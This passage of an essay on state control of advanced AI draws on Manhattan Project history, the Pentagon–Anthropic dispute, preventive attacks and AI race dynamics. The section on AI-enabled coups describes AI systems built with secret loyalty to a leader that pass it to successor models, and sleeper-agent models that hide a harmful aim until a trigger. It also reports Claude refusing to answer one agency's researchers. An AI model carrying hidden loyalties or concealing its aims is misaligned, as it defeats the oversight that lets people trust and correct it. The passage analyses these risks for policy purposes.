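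### Doubts that reached the top too late

Groves divided the Manhattan Project into compartments, so that each person knew only what his own job required. This limited what a spy could learn, but it also meant that a scientist who questioned a policy had to send his concerns through the managers responsible for it.

In June 1945 a group of Chicago scientists proposed in *The Franck Report* that the United States first demonstrate the bomb on a desert or barren island, before observers from many countries. James Franck, who led the group, took the report to Washington but was told that Stimson was away. He left it at Stimson's office with a covering note in which Arthur Compton, the head of the Chicago laboratory, complained that the report overlooked the lives the bomb might save. It's unclear whether Stimson ever read it. Four senior scientists who advised him, including Compton and Oppenheimer,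 did consider a demonstration, but they reported on 16 June that they could propose none likely to end the war.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had less success. He was the first to think of a nuclear chain reaction, in 1933, and had tried hard to keep the idea secret from Germany. In July 1945 he and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless the surrender terms had been made public in detail and Japan had refused them. Szilard gave it to Compton on 19 July. Compton sent it to Groves's deputy on 24 July, and Groves kept it until 1 August before passing it to Stimson's office. Truman, who was in Germany, never saw it. The government kept the petition classified for years after the war.

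Truman might well have made the same decision if he had read everything. In a poll of 150 Chicago scientists that July, only 15% favoured using the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective. The most popular choice, with 46%, was a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender, though some who chose it may have meant an attack on a city. But Truman decided without knowing that many of the people who understood the weapon best had doubts about how to use it.

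Secrecy can also delay information that a programme's leaders would welcome. In 1941 the British sent the Americans their encouraging MAUD report. Lyman Briggs, the official in charge of the small American programme, filed it away without showing it to his scientists. According to Ord, the American government acted only after Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist from the British team, flew over to find out why nobody had replied. It then spent more than a hundred times as much in the next three years as in the previous three.

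### The sponsor as judge of safety

An agency that has to deliver a weapon has a strong incentive to believe its work is safe. Even honest experts within it may give the work the benefit of the doubt, and secrecy makes it hard for anyone else to check. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe correctly calculated that it could not. But a few people inside the programme judged a danger to everyone on Earth, and no one outside could examine their work.

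The Atomic Energy Commission had this double role for 28 years. In the spring of 1953 more than 4,000 sheep died after grazing downwind of its test site in Nevada. Some of the vets who examined them suspected radiation. The commission decided that malnutrition and disease were more likely causes, and in 1956 it won the lawsuit the farmers had brought. In 1982 the judge from that case reviewed newly released documents and ruled that government officials had deceived his court. An appeals court overturned his ruling, so the farmers were never paid. But in 1990 Congress agreed to compensate people downwind who had developed certain cancers.

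Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and made a separate regulator responsible for the safety of civilian reactors. Weapons work went to the agency that took over the commission's laboratories.

### What the 1946 Act changed

After the war, Congress had its first real chance to decide how to govern atomic energy. The War Department wanted a powerful commission that military officers could serve on, with heavy penalties for leaks. Many scientists lobbied against this, and Congress instead passed a bill by Senator Brien McMahon, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946.

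The Atomic Energy Act moved the programme from the army to a commission of five civilians, whom the president chose and the Senate confirmed. It also set up a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives, which the commission had to keep "fully and currently informed". The government became the sole owner of bomb material and of nearly all the plants that could make it.

The Act kept the secrecy and in some ways extended it. Information about bombs, bomb material or atomic power was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even if that person had no connection with the government. Passing it on with intent to harm the United States could carry the death penalty. Officials were still so anxious to keep the size of the arsenal secret that when they reported it to Truman in 1947, they left the numbers blank on the page and told him aloud. Less than four months after it took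 over, the civilian commission gave the order to hide the plutonium experiments.

The Act also ended cooperation with Britain, which had helped to start the project. Most of Congress didn't know that Roosevelt had promised Churchill full collaboration, because the promise was still secret after the war. McMahon later said he would have written a different law if he had known. Five months after Truman signed the Act, Britain decided to build its own bomb.

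### The case for government control

Despite this record, there are good reasons to prefer a government to a company. A government can vet staff for months, guard sites with soldiers and have its intelligence services look for foreign agents. AI companies would struggle to resist a determined foreign state on their own. But government protection can fail, as it did when Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project.

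Voters can remove a president, but they have no say over who runs an AI company. A legislature can cut a public programme's budget or summon its director. During the war, Congress knew too little to use either power effectively, but the joint committee of 1946 showed that a small group of legislators could be given access to the secrets.

A government doesn't have to sell anything, so it can stop a dangerous experiment without losing customers or alarming investors. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), and any long pause in its work would cost shareholders a great deal. But governments have deadlines too. The US Army hurried to test the first atomic bomb before Truman met Stalin at the Potsdam conference in July 1945.

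All three arguments support government regulation or protection of laboratories more strongly than government ownership. A government can guard a private laboratory, or forbid it to release a dangerous model, without running it.

### How far have states taken charge of AI?

In late 2026 neither the American nor the Chinese government was publicly known to be running a programme to build superintelligence. Both paid for research, bought AI systems and tried to steer the companies that made the best models. The table lists their main measures.

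| Measure | Role | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| American commission's proposal, 2024 | Would fund research | Advises Congress to race for human-level AI |
| Genesis Mission, 2025 | Funds and coordinates research | Applies AI to science |
| American order on pre-release review, 2026 | Reviews models | Provides for official examination before release |
| White House accord, 2026 | Self-regulation by companies | Promises internal checks and outside reviews |
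| Super Intelligence Force, 2026 | Coordinates government policy | Prepares a report for the president |
| China's state funds and "AI Plus" plan | Fund and coordinate industry | Spread AI through the economy |
| China's rules on public AI services | Regulate | Require checks and registration before release |

The proposal that sounds most like the atomic programme came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In November 2024 it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people at most intellectual work. The commission proposed giving AI and data-centre companies long-term contracts and priority in obtaining supplies. It gave little detail on who would run the programme or judge its safety. There is no public sign that Congress has created one.

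President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order a year later. The government website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes it as a science initiative that brings together companies, universities, 15 federal agencies and the Energy Department's national laboratories. Some of these laboratories date from the Manhattan Project, but their task here is to use AI for research, and the description does not mention building a superintelligence.

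The name of the website is misleading. On 29 September 2026 Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. The technology did not change with its name, as Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* points out, so an American official who talks about Super Intelligence may mean an ordinary chatbot.

Trump signed the White House accord on the same day with executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. The companies agreed to assess risks, check their models internally and admit outside reviewers. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, signing was voluntary and the accord seems to have no legal force. Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, although some of the companies have asked for it. The 2026 order on pre-release review comes closer to regulation than the accord,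 but it still leaves model-building to the companies.

In October Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a committee led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* lists three other members, senior officials from the defence department, the trade regulator and the government's personnel office. The committee has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's role in it. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that it will not act as a research laboratory. Nothing published by early October gave it the power to enforce the accord.

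In *From "Artificial Intelligence" to "Super Intelligence"*, Mei (2026) compares the Force to the "leading groups" that China often sets up, in which senior officials from several ministries work on one national task. Mei argues that the American government and its AI companies are growing closer because the companies now need the state's help with chips, land and electricity.

In 2017 China's government set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. In January 2025 it started a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), and that August it published its "AI Plus" plan for spreading the technology through the economy. Private companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba still build the leading Chinese models, but the government regulates them more strictly than the American government regulates American companies. Since 2023, anyone offering the Chinese public a generative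 AI service that could influence public opinion has had to carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. The checks focus heavily on political content, so we learn little from them about whether a model is dangerous in other ways.

Either China or the United States could also have a secret programme. China has worked in secret on chip-making machines, and American spy agencies have requested AI chips, but neither fact is evidence of a state laboratory trying to build superintelligence.

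### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

The American government has so far bought its AI from companies, and its quarrel with Anthropic shows how much control it can exert as a customer. In July 2025 the defence department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for work including foreign intelligence and offensive hacking, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and kill people without human control.

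That autumn the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to give up its last two limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a risk to the department's supply chain or use a wartime production law to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused again. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and in March the department formally designated it a supply chain risk.

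The two sides disagreed about who should judge whether the model was safe enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that military decisions belong to the government but argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people on its own. The department replied that a supplier must not have a veto over lawful operations. Emil Michael, the official who made the department's case, feared that Anthropic might stop its software from working. He cited an executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation abroad. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding.

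The courts reached different conclusions because the department had used two laws. In August Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation. She found that Anthropic could not interfere with Claude once it was on the department's systems, and that the government had punished the company for criticising it. She also pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before he called it a threat.

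On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the law covers any supplier who might limit a product's use, whatever the motive. They answered the point about interference by saying that the department could not use AI systems "trapped in amber" and would need new versions of Claude, which Anthropic would train (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The judges also gave weight to evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). Judge Lin had found that this agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic soon fixed the problem.

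Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says the ruling lets the government use a law associated with hostile suppliers against American companies whose terms it dislikes.

The dispute was unresolved in late November 2026, and the designation remained in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed several rulings that favoured the government. The department told reporters that it had stopped using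 Anthropic's products (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*), but in a television interview on 20 November Michael said only that it was not using Claude for war activities or for the things Anthropic refuses to do.

Anthropic has commercial reasons to defend its terms, and it is somewhat odd for a company to decide what an elected government's army may do. But if the department decides alone, it will be judging the reliability of a weapon it is eager to use, much as the Atomic Energy Commission judged the safety of fallout from its own tests.

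### One national project or several?

A government that wanted more control than a contract gives could merge the leading companies into a single project. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, researchers at Forethought, leaned against this idea in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (2024), though they were unsure.

Merging the American AI companies into a single project would end the race between them. Each company now has a reason to cut corners on safety because a competitor might release a better model first. A single project could slow down without losing to a domestic competitor. It could also pool the companies' chips, and by the rough formula in the section on rivals in AI, each doubling of compute adds about three months to a lead. But Hadshar and Davidson think a national project could make the international race fiercer. China would notice the project and may well mobilise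 in response.

The effect on security is just as uncertain. A single project has fewer sites to guard and could get the full protection of the state. But it would also be the most attractive target for spies, and one theft could expose all of its work. The government could get much of the security benefit without a merger by helping several companies protect their models.

Several projects can check one another. If one company claims that its model is safe, competitors can test similar models and object. A single project might make a mistake that nobody outside it could notice. The American government partly accepted this argument even for nuclear weapons. In 1952 it opened a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, partly because Teller and his allies had complained that Los Alamos was working too slowly on the fusion bomb. The two laboratories competed for decades, which improved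 the designs, but the public gained no more say because both belonged to the same agency.

Hadshar and Davidson worry most that a single project would concentrate power. Competition limits what any one company can charge or demand, and it gives the government a choice of suppliers. Whoever controlled a single project would face no domestic rival with comparable AI.

### Could the people in charge seize power?

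*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) develops this worry in detail. Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey him. Very advanced AI could remove this limit on power, and a small group, or one person, might take over a democracy.

A few people could use AI to seize power in at least three ways. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him alone. The head of an AI project could secretly build systems that appear to serve the law but are loyal to him, and have them pass on this loyalty when they design the next generation. Or a small group could keep the best models for themselves and use them to plan a coup, design weapons or hack into the army's robots. They would not need to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units did not intervene.

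The argument depends on how much work the AI could do. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could perform about 10²³ calculations a second. Estimates for the human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI were as efficient as the brain, then

number of copies = 10²³ / 10¹⁷ to 10²³ / 10¹³ = 1 million to 10 billion

Davidson and colleagues think the higher end is more plausible. Anyone on the Manhattan Project's huge staff could have leaked its secrets or quit as Rotblat did, but a project staffed by loyal AI systems would have no employees who could do either.

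A head of government could use the programme's AI to seize power, though the AI would probably have to be far more capable than it was in 2025, and perhaps few leaders would want to try. The head of a private company could try the same thing, but a government takeover would give control of the AI to a president who already commands the army. A single state project therefore looks like the riskiest arrangement, unless other institutions can see what it is doing.

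### Safeguards and their weak points

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to obey the law and to refuse to assist a coup or plant secret loyalties in later models. They also want similar rules in government contracts. The Anthropic case shows how hard it may be to hold a government to such rules. Anthropic could neither enforce its written limits on the department's systems nor see how the military was using Claude. Limits trained into the model would be harder to ignore, but the appeals court treated Anthropic's power to shape Claude's behaviour as a reason to exclude the company.

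Independent experts could also inspect models, their training data and their code for hidden loyalties. Researchers have built experimental "sleeper agents", AI models that conceal a harmful aim until a particular signal appears, so inspectors would know roughly what to look for. They might still miss a hidden loyalty, because a project far ahead of everyone else would have better AI for hiding it than the inspectors had for finding it.

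Strong internal security would make tampering harder if it also applied to the project's most senior people, but they usually write the security rules. Groves could delay Szilard's petition because the system gave him control over what reached the president. Staff would need a way to report to Congress or a court without their managers' permission, though each such channel makes leaks a little more likely.

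Sharing the best models with the legislature, the courts and several agencies would prevent any one office from having a monopoly, but more people could then steal or misuse them. As a compromise, these bodies could use the models on secure government computers without receiving the weights, although whoever ran the computers could cut off their access.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers and never let one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. Generals would probably object that divided systems work badly together in war. The suppliers would also have to be independent, because models trained on one another's outputs could share a hidden fault.

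Better oversight by the legislature is perhaps the most familiar safeguard, and the joint committee of 1946 is the obvious model. Its members received secret information and had real influence. But they became some of the strongest supporters of nuclear weapons and nuclear power, and Congress abolished the committee in 1977. Legislators whose importance depends on a programme may not examine it very critically. Rotating the members and giving them their own technical staff would help, though good AI researchers are expensive and most work for the companies.

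Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections. They think this would be harder once the rules were in place and widely accepted, and that politicians have reason to agree to them while nobody knows who will be in charge when the technology arrives. Congress, by contrast, wrote its rules for atomic energy a year after the bombing of Hiroshima, when the United States already had an arsenal.

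## What do rivals do when they cannot catch up in time?

A state that expects to lose a technology race can attack the leader's programme, sabotage it, take more risks with its own work, or accept the result. Governments have usually accepted it. Their attacks mostly delayed the target by months or years, and one seems to have made the target try harder. In the best-known cases, the attacker was stronger than the target and already had the technology. These cases are therefore better evidence of what an attack can achieve than of whether a lagging state would dare to attack the leader, which is the fear with AI.

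### When does a preventive attack make sense?

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, trace such attacks to poor information. If a state could see everything its rival was building, they argue, there would be peace, because the threat of an attack would stop the rival from starting. But a rival that can hide its work may hope to finish a weapon in secret before the other state can stop it. Because the other state knows this, it may attack without proof that the rival is building one.

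In simplified form, a state attacks if

belief × loss > cost of war

Suppose a state thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival's programme exists. It expects to lose 40% of everything it has at stake if the programme succeeds, and 10% if it attacks (all these numbers are invented). Its expected loss from the programme is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, or 12%. This is more than the 10% it would lose by attacking, so it attacks, although it thinks there is a 70% chance that the programme doesn't exist. If concealment lowers its estimate that the programme exists to 20%, the expected loss falls to 8% and it doesn't attack.

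With these numbers, the attacker needs to be only 25% sure. If losses from war fell to 0.04, it would need to be only 10% sure, and attacks on such thin evidence would hit an innocent state nine times out of ten. This helps explain why, in Debs and Monteiro's model, states are more likely to launch preventive wars against countries that are not arming when such wars are more effective. The threat of attack also deters some countries that would have armed, so a larger share of suspects are innocent.

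Inspections reduce the danger only if the attacker trusts them to find a hidden programme. Suppose it thinks inspectors would find an existing programme half the time. If they find nothing, the attacker's belief that a programme exists falls from 0.3 to about 0.18 and the expected loss falls to 0.07, so it does not attack. But if it thinks its rival hides things so well that inspectors would find a programme only one time in ten, the belief falls only to 0.28, the expected loss is still 0.11, and it attacks.

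Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. United Nations inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no active nuclear programme, but this reassured few people in Washington because of Iraq's earlier deception. American leaders also expected a short and fairly cheap war. Some of them probably wanted to remove Saddam Hussein whatever the inspectors found, and to that extent the theory explains less of the decision to invade.

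The rule also assumes that an attack would prevent the whole loss. If it would prevent only half, the attacker in the first example would gain 0.06 but lose 0.1 by fighting, so it should not attack.

### What past attacks achieved

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had bought from France. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium. Drawing on Iraqi sources, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb without firmly deciding to build one. After the attack Saddam Hussein started a secret weapons programme. By a commonly cited count, its staff grew from about 400 to about 7,000 over the following decade.

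The attack also forced Iraq to switch from the reactor to uranium enrichment, which was harder and slower but easier to hide. Iraq still had no bomb ten years later, when it lost the Gulf War and inspectors dismantled the programme. So Israel may have gained time, but it also faced a more determined opponent, whose work foreign intelligence services largely missed.

Israel's attack on the Syrian reactor at al-Kibar in September 2007 was more successful. Syria cleared away the ruins and, as far as anyone knows, never tried again. It had relied on North Korean help and had few nuclear engineers of its own. Israel did not admit to the attack until 2018, which made it easier for the Syrian government not to retaliate. Civil war broke out in 2011, so nobody can say whether Syria would eventually have rebuilt the reactor.

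Sabotage can damage a programme with less risk of war. Stuxnet, a computer program that the United States and Israel reportedly wrote, made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. It probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges in 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them, and its output of enriched uranium kept rising. Estimates of the delay to the programme range from almost nothing to about two years.

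In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites and killed some of its nuclear scientists. The United States joined on 22 June, dropping 14 of its heaviest bunker-busting bombs on Natanz and Fordow. President Trump said the sites had been obliterated. In an early report, American intelligence estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Before the war Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Iran restricted inspections after the attack, and the IAEA could no longer verify where the uranium was.

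On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, on a much larger scale, and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A ceasefire followed in April. The attackers justified this second war partly by Iran's nuclear programme, which their strikes eight months earlier were supposed to have ended. Iran had been negotiating with the United States before both attacks, so other governments may conclude that talks offer little protection.

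Attacks seem to work best against a state that depends on foreign help and has its whole program in one place. Iran, by contrast, had trained its own engineers, spread its work over several sites and kept material it could move. These advantages would matter even more in AI.

### Why the United States did not attack China

American officials discussed war with the Soviet Union before 1949 (see the next section), but they came closer to planning an attack on a specific nuclear programme, China's, in the early 1960s. One adviser recalled that President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test was likely to be "the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) quotes another official, who remembered Kennedy wondering aloud whether an anonymous aeroplane could destroy the Chinese plants, since there were only a couple.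 Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) reproduces a diary entry by Glenn Seaborg, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, about a White House meeting in June 1963. The State Department's published record leaves out the entry's passage about an "accidental drop".

Documents contradict the later claim by McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser under Kennedy and then Lyndon Johnson, that discussion of attacking China's nuclear program was "talk, not serious planning or real intent". Officials drew up contingency plans for air attacks and considered a raid by commandos from Taiwan. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* reports that the Joint Chiefs of Staff studied options that included nuclear weapons, and that Bundy wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike.

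Nobody in Washington doubted that China had a nuclear programme, so the belief in the formula was close to 1. Officials disagreed about the other terms, and estimates of the loss varied enormously. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) describes a Pentagon office which thought that by 1980 a serious conflict with China might kill 100 million Americans. Analysts at RAND and the State Department expected a nuclear China to stay cautious. In late 1963 Robert Johnson of the State Department concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in East Asia.

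An attack looked risky because the United States would have had to act alone. Kennedy raised the problem with Nikita Khrushchev in Vienna in 1961, and American officials later proposed joint action, but the Soviets refused. By the late summer of 1964, when a Chinese test seemed close, President Johnson was also campaigning for election and wanted to avoid a confrontation.

An attack might not have worked either. A State Department study of April 1964 warned that bombers could miss important plants and that China would then go on building the bomb. This was a reasonable worry. American analysts expected China to use plutonium, but the uranium for the test of 16 October came from the enrichment plant at Lanzhou, which they had misjudged. An attack on the suspected plutonium reactor at Baotou would have left that plant intact.

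The United States announced China's coming nuclear test two weeks in advance to soften its effect on world opinion. Afterwards it tried to slow the Chinese programme with trade controls, and took more interest in a treaty to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Officials still discussed using force, but only as a response to major Chinese aggression. Burr judges that the calmer forecasts of Chinese behaviour proved more accurate.

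American threats had also helped create China's programme. Mao Zedong decided to build a bomb during a confrontation with the United States over islands near Taiwan, and told his colleagues in 1956 that China needed one if it did not want to be bullied. In Debs and Monteiro's account, the threat of attack should stop a state from arming, but China went ahead, and the Americans never attacked.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

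*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) applies the idea of preventive attack to AI. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They claim that rivals will sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance, because the leader would either control a superintelligence and be able to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, and think it already describes the position of the major powers.

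Rivals could interfere first by spying, then by secretly corrupting a training run or damaging its equipment with a cyberattack. If that failed, they could openly attack power supplies or bomb data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make these steps clear to one another, and to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the standoff in which nuclear states deter each other from using their weapons. Under MAIM, however, states threaten a rival that is still developing the technology. This has the same weakness as any preventive attack, because the states making the threat have to decide on incomplete evidence whether a programme has gone too far.

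Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, objected in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips, buildings and electricity reveal little about a laboratory's methods, as the surprise over DeepSeek showed. A rival could therefore miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project. If it spied more to reduce these errors, the other side might think it was preparing to attack.

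Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that a rival does not need perfect knowledge. Only a few laboratories matter, their security is weak, and spies can read what their researchers write to one another. Hendrycks and Khoja would focus on attempts to hand AI research over to AI completely, which would need a lot of computing power and be hard to hide from a good intelligence service.

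The reply works better for detecting a programme than for deciding when to act. The share of Anthropic's research that AI mostly carried out grew to about a quarter during 2026, and a rival watching it would have had no obvious moment to issue a warning. The reply also relies on laboratories staying easy to penetrate, but their governments want them to be more secure.

Other critics doubt that a rival would carry out the threat, because bombing a data centre in the United States or China means attacking a nuclear power. Suppose the rival expects to lose everything, counted as a loss of 1, if the leader succeeds. It is 30% sure that a bid is under way and thinks an attack has an even chance of stopping it. Attacking then averts an expected loss of 0.3 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.15. If the rival also sees a one-in-five chance that the attack leads to a ruinous nuclear war, the expected loss from war is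 at least 0.2, and it should not attack. Hendrycks and his colleagues can answer that the first steps carry much less risk than bombing. But the quietest sabotage deters least, because the victim may blame a software fault.

Sabotage might not delay the leader for long either. AI companies' total computing power has doubled every seven months. If a leading state's computing power grew at that rate, and it lost half its chips but kept buying new ones as planned, it would regain its old total in about four months. It could also keep copies of its model weights elsewhere. Destroying chip factories would do more lasting harm, but the most important ones are in Taiwan and supply much of the world.

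### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a similar argument against Americans who want their country to race for superintelligence. Those Americans believe that the first state to have it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that other governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both beliefs are true, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival and might attack it before it was finished.

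They allow three exceptions. Rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then they would not be racing and the United States would have no reason to hurry. The United States might keep its progress secret, which they consider unlikely because the project would be so large. Or rivals might think their chance of winning is good enough to make a war unnecessary, but then the race would have to be so close that the leader had no time for safety.

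The third exception best fits the situation in 2026. The leading Chinese models are only some months behind the American ones, and the Chinese government has more reason to keep trying to catch up than to start a war. If Katzke and Futerman are right, an American policy that widened the gap to two years could make an attack more likely. But China may also be holding back because its leaders do not expect AI to bring decisive military power. If so, a wider gap would matter less.

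Simulation games offer some support for the link between falling behind and attacking. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin et al., 2024) reviews 43 games in which players acted as governments and AI companies. The losing side often used military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI. The evidence is weak because it rests on three organisers' memories, and because players risk nothing when they start an imaginary war. In many of the games, both sides reached the most powerful AI at about the same time, and theft of model weights was among the most common events.

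Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", in which each prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing no matter what the other does. The table shows what one state gets in each case. The numbers come from their table, which lists each pair in the reverse of the usual order.

| | The other holds back | The other races |
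|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| This state races | 2 | 1 |

The numbers also show how much trust a state needs. If q is the probability that the other state holds back, this state should hold back when

10q > 2q + 1 × (1 − q)

This is true whenever q is above 1/9, or about 11%. Inspections could be quite poor and still provide that much confidence.

This result depends almost entirely on the 2, the value of racing alone. Katzke and Futerman set it low because they expect the winner to face war, loss of control over its AI, or the end of its own democracy. A government more confident of avoiding these might set the value at 9, and would then hold back only if it was at least 50% sure that the other side would too. At any value above 10, it would race even if it trusted the other side completely, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma.

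An example in the same paper requires far more trust than the table does. In it, the United States sees a 10% chance that it will lose control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not. It considers both outcomes equally disastrous, so it races. It is 80% sure that China would hold back, but it would have to be more than 90% sure to stop. The example leaves out the risk of war, which would make racing less attractive, but it shows that the agreement could need very good inspections.

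Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspections because they expect a superintelligence project to need enormous new data centres and to look different from commercial AI. They accept that better methods or training spread over many sites would make such a project harder to detect. Their expectation that it would look different from commercial AI has held up badly. In 2026 the companies that sell AI to the public were also automating AI research, and the two kinds of work look the same from outside a data centre.

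### Cutting safety to go faster

A lagging state can also try to catch up by taking risks that it would otherwise avoid. The Soviet Union did this with its first plutonium reactor, at Mayak. Corrosion forced the operators to unload the reactor early in 1949, and uranium was too scarce to throw away. Workers took out the fuel and sorted the usable pieces by hand, and many received large doses of radiation. The plant also dumped radioactive waste into the Techa River, which villagers downstream drank from. The United States took risks too, even though it was ahead. Its plutonium plant at Hanford released radioactive iodine over the surrounding countryside. So falling behind was not the only cause of such conduct, but it probably made the Soviet managers less willing to stop.

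In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han tested whether competition has this effect on ordinary people. They paired volunteers online as rival technology companies. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

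Players who won or tied risked losing everything at the end if they had chosen Unsafe. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which they had done so, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Even when the maximum was 90%, choosing Unsafe once could raise a player's average score. Two players who chose Safe throughout a nine-round race would get 59 points each, including half the prize. If one of them chose Unsafe once, that player would win the whole prize and have 110.4 points, with a 10% risk of losing them, for an average of about 99.

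Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The results supported neither of the hypotheses they had registered in advance. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices.

The clearest result, from a later exploratory analysis, was that players copied their opponents. Players who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if their opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

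The evidence for the effect in the title is much weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third in one version of the analysis, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and by about a quarter in another, which was not significant (p = 0.113). After a round in which only the player had chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, with players who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because players got ahead by choosing Unsafe.

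The experiment differs greatly from a contest between states. Its players had only a few pounds at stake, and a player who cut corners endangered only their own winnings. A government that cuts corners on AI could harm its rivals and everyone else. That might make it more careful, or it might take the danger less seriously because others would share it. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest testing next whether monitoring or a coordinated slowdown would stop players from copying each other's unsafe choices.

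## Did the United States try to turn its atomic monopoly into global control?

In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would have controlled atomic energy everywhere, including in America. The Soviet Union refused the terms, and the American government never tried to impose them by force. Whether force could have worked is still disputed, because for most of its monopoly the United States had few bombs and few aircraft able to carry them.

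### How the offer came about

American officials first tried to use the bomb as diplomatic leverage. Secretary of State James Byrnes went to a conference in London in September 1945 expecting the bomb to make the Soviets more accommodating. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket and conceded nothing important. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, write that Byrnes accepted a more cooperative policy after realising that the monopoly was not helping him.

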